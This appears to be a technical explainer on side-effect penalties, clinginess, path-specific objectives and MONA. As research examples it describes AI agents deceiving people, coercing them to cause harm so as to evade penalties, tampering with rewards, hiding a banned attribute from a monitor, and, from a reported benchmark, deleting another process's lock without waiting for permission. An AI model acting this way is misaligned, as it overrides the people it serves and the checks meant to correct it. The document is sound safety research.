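Side-effect penalties can go wrong when other people are changing the world too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the penalty measures change from the world's starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. Measuring change from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the person in this test never reacts to the agent, so passing it shows that the agent will leave alone what people were going to do regardless, and gives little evidence about what it will do when people respond to it.

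A penalty that simply compares the outcome with inaction counts everything new that people do in response as the agent's impact. An agent asked to find a cure for cancer could reduce its penalty by keeping the cure secret, because publishing it would lead doctors to treat millions of patients. Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of situations for checking such penalties, includes a system that paints a car pink. The owner will notice and post about it online, which changes the state of many computers and what many people think. The system can avoid most of these effects by tricking the owner into thinking the car is still its old colour.

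Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this fault clinginess. A clingy agent avoids causing certain effects and also stops other people from causing them.

Turner illustrates why this problem is hard to fix with a small forest fire in California. An agent might start the fire itself, persuade someone to start it, accidentally incite someone, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, there would have been no fire if the agent had done nothing. An agent that could foresee all of these effects and was penalized for them would have a reason to restrain anyone its actions might influence. Turner proposed modeling people as agents who make choices, rather than as more objects in the world, and looking for a comparison that doesn't penalize the AI for those choices.

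### Turner's three comparisons

Turner assumes an AI that can predict people and the physical world perfectly and knows who all the relevant people are. Let $E(h, m)$ be the set of immediate and delayed side effects when people act according to $h$ and the AI follows the plan $m$. Let $h_m$ be what people do when they see the AI carry out $m$, and $h_\varnothing$ what they do when they see it do nothing.

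The naive comparison charges the AI for every effect that would not have happened if it had done nothing:

$$E(h_m, m) \setminus E(h_\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

where the backslash means "leaving out". This works in a single turn, when nobody has time to react. Over several turns it produces the clingy behaviour above.

The second comparison has the AI do nothing while people act as if they had seen it act:

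$$E(h_m, m) \setminus E(h_m, \varnothing)$$

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes the same sort of mixture, asking how students would do in a test if a university lecture were not online but attendance were the same as if it were online. In Turner's setting, suppose a person sees the robot at work and decides to smash a vase that was within reach all along. The vase breaks in both worlds, so the robot receives no penalty for it.

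This fails if the AI's earlier actions affect what people can do later. Suppose the AI pushes a vase to the left, within reach of a person who then decides to break it. In the comparison world the AI never pushed the vase, so the person strikes at empty space and the vase survives. The AI is then penalized for a breakage that the person chose.

Turner's third comparison therefore goes turn by turn. Let $m^{:t}$ be the AI's plan up to turn $t$ followed by inaction, and $h_m^{:t}$ the same for people. For each turn, the AI predicts two futures that differ only in whether it acted on that turn:

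$$E(h_m^{:t},\, m^{:t}) \setminus E(h_m^{:t},\, m^{:t-1})$$

When the AI pushes the vase, the person hasn't touched it yet, and nobody acts afterwards in either future, so the vase stays whole in both. By the turn when the person breaks it, the push has already happened in both futures, so the vase breaks in both. The AI receives a penalty for moving the vase but not for the breakage.

Cutting a plan short creates a new error, though. Suppose the AI pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. If we stop the plan after the push, the vase hits the floor, so the AI pays for a breakage that never takes place. Turner's final version counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time step, when the whole plan runs:

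$$E(h_m, m)\ \cap\ \bigcup_t \Big( E(h_m^{:t},\, m^{:t}) \setminus E(h_m^{:t},\, m^{:t-1}) \Big)$$

The number of simulations grows with the number of turns but not with the number of people. The four versions charge the AI for a broken vase in the following cases:

| What happens | Naive comparison | People act as if they had seen the AI act | Turn by turn | Turn by turn, actual effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
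| The AI breaks the vase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person reacts to the AI by breaking a vase already within reach | Yes | No | No | No |
| The AI moves the vase within reach and a person breaks it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The AI pushes the vase off a table and catches it | No | No | Yes | No |
| The AI threatens a person, who breaks a vase already within reach | Yes | No | No | No |

### What each comparison charges for

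Both schemes can be described in terms of direct and mediated effects, though Turner did not use those terms. The naive comparison penalizes the AI for the total effect of its action. The second penalizes it for the direct effect, with the human response held at the value it takes under that action. In the clinician example, with the fluids recommendation standing in for inaction, the total effect is 0.34 and the direct effect is 0.24. Recovery is penalized even though it is good, because an impact penalty counts change in either direction. The direct effect is also the part of an effect that Triantafyllou and colleagues later attributed to the environment, with everyone's later actions held fixed.

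The 0.24 includes the 0.10 of interaction, the part of the effect that needs both the drug and the extra monitoring. In the pushed vase case, the whole effect is interaction, because neither the push nor the blow would have broken the vase alone. The second comparison assigns all of the interaction to the AI, so it gets this case wrong by Turner's standard.

The turn-by-turn comparison predicts the result of each AI action as if nobody responded to it. If "no response" means no extra monitoring, and we leave aside the final check on what actually happens, the AI's penalty in the clinician example would be only 0.10, which is the controlled direct effect. The repairs therefore reduce the penalty from 0.34 to 0.24 to 0.10 without any new information about the patients or the clinicians. They differ in how much of a jointly produced result they attribute to the AI.

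The comparisons also need counterfactuals that are hard to obtain outside a simulator. The vase's position affects both what the person does and whether the vase breaks, so it is a recanting witness in the second comparison. An AI with perfect foresight can still work out the answer, but a real one would depend on its model of what this particular person would have done, and experiments can't fully check that model.

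### Getting people to do the damage

The last row of the table shows the problem with not penalizing the AI for human reactions. If the AI threatens someone into breaking a vase, the person breaks it in both futures, so the AI gets no penalty for the breakage. Turner describes two ways to exploit this. An AI that can influence people only through what they observe can threaten them with something terrible, and one that can act on them more directly can use more direct coercion. Persuasion would work just as well, because the comparison doesn't distinguish giving in to a threat from following a suggestion.

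An AI with good goals would have no reason to do any of this, but designers want an impact penalty mainly as protection in case the goals are wrong. An AI with the wrong goals would get the people around it to cause its most harmful effects. Turner concludes that the penalty is useless to the extent that the AI can manipulate people.

Turner did not think a better formula would remove the problem. Penalizing the AI for every side effect, including those of people's choices, gives it an incentive to deprive people of their freedom to act, but a designer who exempts all the effects of people's choices is assuming that people can't be corrupted. For penalties between these extremes, reducing one problem makes the other worse.

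To avoid the trade-off, a designer would have to penalise coercion but not ordinary influence. Turner asks how to do that without relying on values, and contrasts an AI that forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase with an AI that does something, after which the person decides to break a vase "for some reason". Both cases have the same causal graph, with an arrow from the AI to the person and another from the person to the vase. The strength of the first arrow doesn't distinguish coercion from ordinary influence either, because a warning that a building is on fire also changes almost everyone's behaviour.

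Turner ended up somewhat more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable, but had investigated only briefly and acknowledged that he might have missed a formulation. He had a hunch that such a formulation would use something like the Shapley value. The version that Triantafyllou and colleagues later developed is not encouraging, because it gave no credit to a planner whose instructions worked only through the actors who followed them. An AI that gets people to do its damage is in the same position.

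### Can a penalty avoid both faults?

One reply to Turner was that putting people in stasis is a very large effect, so a penalty that counted human reactions might teach an agent to avoid undue influence on people rather than to restrain them. This is plausible for restraint that takes a lot of visible force, such as locking everyone indoors. It is less convincing for the pink car, where one small deception prevents many later changes. Turner answered that it is hard to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also giving the agent a strong incentive to undo its own work.

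Filan's collection has a test for each side of the trade-off. In the first, an AI could best achieve its objective by releasing tiny robots that eat the world, but making a tasty sandwich is almost as good. It can make the sandwich, release the robots, or talk people into building the robots for it. In the second, an AI receives one task a day from a supervisor. One evening it works out that the next day's task will probably be drastic, such as starting an ice age. It can wait or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

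According to Filan, an AI using any of the published methods he knew of would make the sandwich, and with most of them it would also leave the sushi alone. So a method can avoid both faults in some situations. But he understood that, by default, an AI using any published method would manipulate the supervisor. He suggested that this case may be harder because the manipulation changes the person's instructions, which then change what the AI does. He reached these conclusions by reasoning about the methods, not by experiment, and they aren't entirely settled. When a commenter suggested that methods with a different baseline would pass the supervisor test, Filan first disagreed and then withdrew his objection.

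Turner's own next proposal, attainable utility preservation, stopped trying to sort effects by who caused them. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s) - V_i(s')\big|$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline, and $V_i(s)$ is the best score the agent could achieve from $s$ on the $i$-th of $n$ reward functions. Since the calculation doesn't excuse effects that pass through people, there is no exemption to exploit. An AI that gained control over a crowd would usually be able to achieve many more goals than before, so it would pay for the control even if it never used it.

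Clinginess is harder to rule out. Turner's list of tactics that could get around the new penalty includes reducing the impact of people's reactions. Turner suggested also penalising any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than inaction would. This extra penalty would apply to an agent that interfered with people only to lower its original penalty, but would not by itself apply to one that stopped people from getting in the way of its task, because that does make the goal more attainable.

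### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the later work concerns the baseline. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline creates its own problem, called offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

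The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline, combined with attainable utility or with a similar measure based on which states the agent can still reach, prevented both offsetting and interference with the sushi. The agent also gains nothing by suppressing people's responses to an action after taking it, because those responses are already part of the next baseline.

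The agent can still gain by suppressing people's responses in advance. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the penalty has to compare what is predicted to follow if the agent acts now and then does nothing with what is predicted to follow if it does nothing now. Those predictions include what people will do. Of two actions that serve the task equally well, the agent will therefore prefer the one that leaves people less inclined, or less able, to respond.

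The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. Suppose a self-driving car accelerates towards a pedestrian in the road. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the collision is part of the baseline and braking counts as the deviation. A baseline in which the car never set off would give it a reason to brake. But *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, points out that undoing an earlier change may cause severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it.

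As the car shows, doing nothing can be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats this as a fundamental problem for both inaction baselines. People also respond to inaction. If a company deployed an AI and it did nothing, the staff would probably decide that the design had failed and try another one. The world "without the agent's action" therefore includes their response to an AI that doesn't work.

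In 2021, Kosoy proposed an alternative, described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026): comparing the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy uses this to judge how well the agent performs, not how much it changes the world. One advantage is that people could set up this comparison in practice.

Another option is to agree on the baseline beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's side effects against a "do nothing" action written into a contract, so that the operator can't choose a more favorable baseline after seeing the price. The contract also lists the parts of the outside world that count, which can include messages to third parties. This partly addresses scapegoating, because a threatening email would count as a side effect regardless of whom we hold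 responsible for what the recipient does next. It wouldn't help where the harmful influence looks like ordinary correspondence.

Other recent work does little to resolve the question of human reactions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. This helps decide how cautious an agent should be, but a designer still has to decide which changes the score should cover.

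According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing impact measures are also limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the state of the environment to be observable. Agents that work on real computer systems already interfere with others, even without a penalty that would make them clingy. *ClashBench* (2026) puts agents in conflict with work that is already running. Under default conditions, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and often disrupted the other work anyway. One agent found that another process was holding a lock on a code repository, deleted the lock and took over. Agents also frequently told the user about the conflict but went on resolving it without waiting for permission.

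A more direct approach to clinginess is to reward an AI for preserving people's power to achieve their own goals, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes. Such an AI would lose reward by restraining people unless that gave them more power overall. It might still deceive them, and the paper lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible results. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it increased total human power. One suggested safeguard is an extra penalty for the gap between how people expect others to behave and how those others actually behave, which would discourage the AI from lying about other people's behavior.

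## Training an agent to ignore the path through people

Clinginess can extend to people's preferences. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a recommender penalized for changing its users' preferences may try to stop them from developing new interests. The alternative is to train the agent on a score that isn't affected by its influence over people.

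### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows whether a training objective has this property. It is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what its training rewards, and the other nodes represent the rest of the world. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable when it chooses. A decision node has no equation until training supplies a policy, and the analysis assumes that this policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

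An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence that variable and doing so is a means to a higher score. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has an instrumental control incentive on the grass but not on the weather, which he would be glad to control but can't affect with his sprinkler.

The formal definition, from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, uses a nested counterfactual. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if changing the first copy alone would change the expected score. In symbols, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some alternative decision $d$ with

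$$E_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,]$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take under $d$, and $o$ is what the agent has observed. The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense. Suppose we train the sepsis AI to maximise recovery. Its best recommendation is the vasopressor, with average recovery of 0.78. If patients still got the vasopressor but clinicians monitored them as they would after a fluids recommendation, recovery would be 0.58. The figures differ, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the clinicians' monitoring.

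A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. Without that path, either $X$ doesn't react to the decision or the score doesn't react to $X$, so swapping in $X_d$ changes nothing. With the path, we can always write equations that produce the incentive, for example by letting each variable on the path copy the one before it. But other equations may fit the same diagram and produce no incentive, because an arrow permits an influence without guaranteeing one. A designer needs to establish that the incentive is absent. A diagram can do this, though it can never establish that an incentive is present, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains.

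In the diagram for a recommender that earns a reward for each click, the posts it shows affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on. Designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the objective so that the altered opinions no longer affect the reward.

### Delicate states

It would be a bad idea to do this for every variable, because an agent with no incentive to control anything would do nothing useful. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the treatment for what they call delicate states, parts of the world that are both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, which can happen for five reasons:

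- There may be no acceptable ranking of its possible values. It may be wrong for a company to decide which political views its users ought to hold.
- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it correctly.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the right reward. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
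- The law may forbid the reward. Paying an agent to move the price of an asset could be market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as we may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

A state is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. An agent influences a state deliberately, in the technical sense used here, if it has an instrumental control incentive on that state and does influence it, whatever is going on inside its neural network. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence that isn't deliberate is unlikely to harm it.

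Simply leaving the delicate state out of the reward is not enough, since a reward for clicks doesn't mention preferences either.

### Scoring an action along the other paths

The path-specific objective applies Pearl's procedure to training. For each decision, it works as follows:

1. Split the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$, such as users' preferences, and a robust part $S$, which is everything else.
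2. Pick a default action $\bar{a}$, which serves as the reference action. Assume that the agent will choose its later actions by some policy $\pi$, normally the one it currently expects to follow.
3. Predict how the delicate state would develop after the default action. Call this prediction $Z_{\bar{a}}$.
4. Take a candidate action $a$ and simulate what follows. Wherever the simulation needs the delicate state, impute the prediction, which means using $Z_{\bar{a}}$ in place of the delicate state that the candidate action would really produce.
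5. Add up the rewards in this simulation to get the candidate's score.
6. Score the other candidates in the same way, and train the agent to choose the one with the highest score.

In symbols, the objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}} - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar{a}}$$

The second term is the same for every candidate, so it makes no difference to the choice and designers can leave it out.

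Suppose we treat the clinicians' monitoring as delicate, with the fluids recommendation as the default. The vasopressor recommendation then scores 0.58 and the fluids recommendation 0.44, a difference of 0.14, which is the natural direct effect. Now suppose the AI attaches a false alarm to its recommendation, which frightens every clinician into ordering extra monitoring. Recovery on the vasopressor rises from 0.78 to 0.90, so ordinary training would teach the AI to raise the alarm. The path-specific score is 0.58 with or without the alarm.

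The graph used for scoring has no arrows from the agent's action to the delicate state $Z$. It also has none from the robust state to $Z$, since an agent could otherwise influence people's preferences by first changing something around them. With no directed path from the decision to $Z$, the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive. The arrows out of $Z$ remain, so the agent still observes what people want and adapts to it.

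The path through people is cut only in the objective, so the agent's actions still affect people in the real world. Designers usually have to compute the score in a simulator, because experiments cannot identify path-specific effects over several steps.

### What to impute

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for predicting the delicate state:

| Baseline | Value imputed for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
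|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | How it would develop if a trusted default policy were in charge | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | How it tends to develop from its present value, by a rule the designers write down | Designers know its natural trend |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the present one | Designers can measure it and expect little change |
| None (ordinary training) | How it develops under the agent's own policy | The incentive does no harm |

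The policy baseline is the most principled, because it corresponds to a real alternative course of action. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to model how people would respond to a system that may never have existed. The fixed state is crude. A recommender for teenagers that used it would judge next year's recommendations by this year's tastes. A bad prediction makes the agent worse at its job, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change people's tastes, as long as the prediction is wrong in the same way whatever the agent does.

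The value imputed to the delicate state must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If it did, the action could affect the score through the imputed value, and the agent could gain by steering that value. Ordinary training is the extreme case, where the imputed value is the state the agent actually brings about.

Leaks can be less obvious than that. Designers might replace real clicks with clicks predicted from users' original opinions. If they fit the prediction model to people who have scrolled through long sequences of posts, the model will learn that certain early posts make later ones more clickable, and the agent will again be rewarded for persuasion. Carey and colleagues suggest fitting the model to people who have each seen only one post. They also warn that a variable that still counts towards the reward, such as the time users spend on the site, can act as a proxy for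 their mood. If it tracks mood closely, an agent may behave much as it would if the reward depended on mood itself.

The imputed value should not depend on the agent's current policy either. If it did, the training target would change every time the agent learned something, and the usual proofs that training converges assume a fixed target.

### An agent, an ice-cream and a river

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in a very small simulated world. An agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. There is a short way beside a river, but a person is standing on it. The agent can take the long way, take the short way, or barge into the person:

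| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An agent with ordinary training barges the person into the river and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the person's position is instead treated as delicate, with a fixed-state baseline, the objective scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way then earns nothing, even after barging, and the best possible score is 1, for the long way.

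With these payoffs, barging and then taking the long way would also score 1. The objective removes the agent's reason to barge without discouraging it from barging. The person stays dry because barging wastes a move, and if wasted moves carry no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid barging first.

The researchers also judged the results by a corrected score that subtracts 11 for each barge. Such a penalty is easy to write down in this toy world, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one.

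| Agent | Average reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the bottom row sometimes barges by accident. At 11 points per barge, the 0.53 gap between its two scores means this happens in about 5% of episodes. After a barge, the baseline updates to the person's present position, which is the river, and the short way becomes worth 10, so the agent takes it. If the designers had frozen the position at the start of the episode, the agent would have stuck to the long way.

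Farquhar and colleagues think that in many cases we want the agent to take the short way after an accident. The agent is adapting to circumstances it did not seek, and refusing the short way would lower even its corrected score without helping the person. This is a fair defence of using the path, but it leaves out helping the person. If a pedestrian accidentally knocked somebody into a river, we would expect the pedestrian to help before going for an ice-cream. The toy world contains no rescue action, and the path-specific objective would give the agent no reason to use one, because pulling the person out also changes the delicate state.

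The clumsy agent earns more ordinary reward than the careful one, 1.43 against 1. If a company trained several agents with the path-specific objective and then kept those with the highest ordinary reward, it would be selecting for accidents. To avoid this, it would have to use the path-specific score to choose among them too.

### When influencing people is the job

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two simple games. In one, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

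Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to defend every time, which deceives the opponent whenever the signaller is weak. The opponent's best reply is to leave defenders alone, so the signaller averages 2.9 points. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller learned to retreat when weak, which is honest, and still averaged 2.8 points.

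In the other game, the signaller sees a number and sends a message to a player who must bet on the number. The signaller scores only through the other player's bet, and one time in ten it can gain more from a wrong bet than a right one. Removing the arrow removes all the reward, so the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. As Sahbane and colleagues note, the method prevents an agent from learning to deceive people, but also from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate with them.

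With their own method, a shield, the agent did learn the honest policy in both games. The shield checks each new policy for deception before accepting it, and keeps the old one if the check fails. But it needs a formal definition of deception and a safe policy to start from, and it works through every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

This is a serious restriction for AI systems that give advice. The bail algorithm in Dane County could affect arrested people only through the judge. If its designers had treated the judge's decision as delicate, every recommendation would have had the same score. They would have needed to treat something narrower as delicate, such as the judge's general trust in the system, and leave the decision in the objective. Path-specific objectives are easiest to apply to a system that has something useful to do besides influencing the people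 whose responses it should ignore.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Several earlier proposals are special cases. In 2016 Taylor suggested that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its effect through some channel. For example, it might pursue reward but ignore how its actions affect the program that computes the reward. Taylor's method scores a decision with the channel set as it would be under some natural decision. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this work mostly considered single decisions and did not separate a robust state from the delicate one.

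Later proposals mostly dealt with agents that tamper with their own reward or feedback. Counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline, giving the agent the reward function people would have arrived at if a default policy had been acting. Current-RF optimisation, as Everitt and colleagues call it, uses a fixed-state baseline. The agent judges future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. *Agent Incentives* takes the same approach with a recommender, rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a frozen, separately trained model of users' preferences.

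Decoupled approval, from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, is less obviously a member of the family. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a human how good the other would be, and learns only from that answer. Suppose one of the available actions is to press a button that adds 100 to every rating. The agent may press it, but the extra 100 goes to whichever action it happened to ask about, so on average pressing the button gains no advantage. In the notation of the method, the expected update is

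$$E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the human's true approval of the action $k$ in state $s$, $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The term with $c$ averages to zero because the agent draws $k$ independently of the action that did the tampering. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, and the decoupled versions avoided it while still doing their task well.

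The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't, and the assumption is especially doubtful for influence on people. If a chatbot flatters a user until they come to think of flattery as good service, it raises their ratings of flattery in particular. The next time it asks the user to rate flattery, the rating will be too high, and drawing the two actions independently doesn't help.

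### Cutting by time instead of by person

All of these methods require somebody to say which variables are delicate. That is hard for an agent built on a language model, which may write code, send messages and read web pages in one session. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, divide the agent's influence by time instead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on the reward that arrives immediately, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on:

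$$r_{MONA}(s_t, a_t) = r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards of all later steps, so it can reinforce an action that sets up cheating five steps later, even if no human understands what the action was for. MONA does not credit the earlier action with the later gain. In the influence diagram, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step.

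The experiments compared the two kinds of training using the same rewards. In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The agent was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

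In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and was much more doubtful about an English applicant with the same figures. To confirm that nationality was driving the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

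A variation on this experiment is the most relevant to influence through people. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen language model, had it make the loan decision, and used that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model inferred it without being trained to. A person who reads a summary is in much the same position as that model. If the approval reflects what the reader went on to do, the agent can again learn to gain approval by influencing the reader. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens after the agent acts.

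An overseer can construct approval in many ways between those extremes. The safest is to predict whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. Predicting how useful the action would be with the agent continuing is less restrictive. The overseer could also give the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect a high reward, and bid up the action without telling anyone why. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and rewards the agent for the result, the agent can gain by influencing the overseer. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

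An approval model that designers keep retraining on outcomes belongs near that far end, even if it scores each action before anything happens. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic training, where one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward they will bring. The diagram for a single decision shows no incentive for the actor to control the future, because its score comes from the critic. But the critic adapts to what happens, so the actor comes to behave as though it had that incentive.

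### How much of a path MONA cuts

MONA cuts the paths that run through later states, whether or not they involve people. A path-specific objective is narrower. It would let a coding agent learn from whether its program eventually worked, and would exclude only the agent's effects on, say, the user's standards. A MONA agent learns about eventual success only through the overseer's forecast, so it misses some valuable strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

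MONA also leaves one path through a person fully open, because the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore does nothing about sycophancy, where a single reply wins approval by telling people what they want to hear. The agent can still learn to influence other people, too, if the overseer foresees that a message will win users over and approves it for that reason. Such influence is better than influence that nobody noticed, because at least one person has understood and endorsed it, but users may see little difference.

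Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still spot and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to become harder as systems improved, and thought MONA might then be necessary, though not sufficient.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when approval comes from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer. It uses a small grid world from the original MONA paper, not a language model. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can block the camera and score twice. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of runs.

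This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

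## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

An agent trained on a path-specific objective has no reason to influence people's preferences, but its actions may still change them. Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, gives a small example in which removing the reason is enough to prevent the influence. A recommender plans a chain of five posts, each linked from the one before, and gets a point for every click. Users who don't click leave the site. Users click on a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks on a panda link becomes fond of pandas and clicks on every panda link after that.

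An ordinary click-maximising recommender shows pandas, because four users in ten will click on all five posts, an average of 2 clicks per user. Cats would average only 0.97 clicks (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). If the designers instead score the same plans by users' original opinions, every panda link has a 40% chance of a click and the panda posts score only 0.66, so the recommender shows cats.

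This works because the panda posts are less popular to begin with. Suppose 55% of users would click on the first one:

| Plan | Average clicks as users really respond | Average clicks scored by original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, 40% click on the first | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, 55% click on the first | 2.75 | 1.16 |

With the higher figure, pandas score higher than cats on both measures. The recommender still makes 55% of people fond of pandas, even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. In examples like this, the new objective changes the agent's behaviour only if influencing people would initially lose it some clicks. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case with the same structure, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current worldview, also happens to radicalise them.

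### Stability

A delicate state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. Pressing the right spots opens the box easily, but fumbling with it at random, or even using it as a mallet, will not. They also give an example from computer security, where requiring people to type a folder's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A secret password would help against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that resist accidents but not attacks.

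Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result. Anything that people can manipulate is unstable under some behaviour, so a designer has to argue that this particular agent, going about its work, won't behave in one of the harmful ways. Farquhar and colleagues call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. They point out that earlier methods, such as using a frozen model of users' preferences to reward a recommender, depended on stability without acknowledging it.

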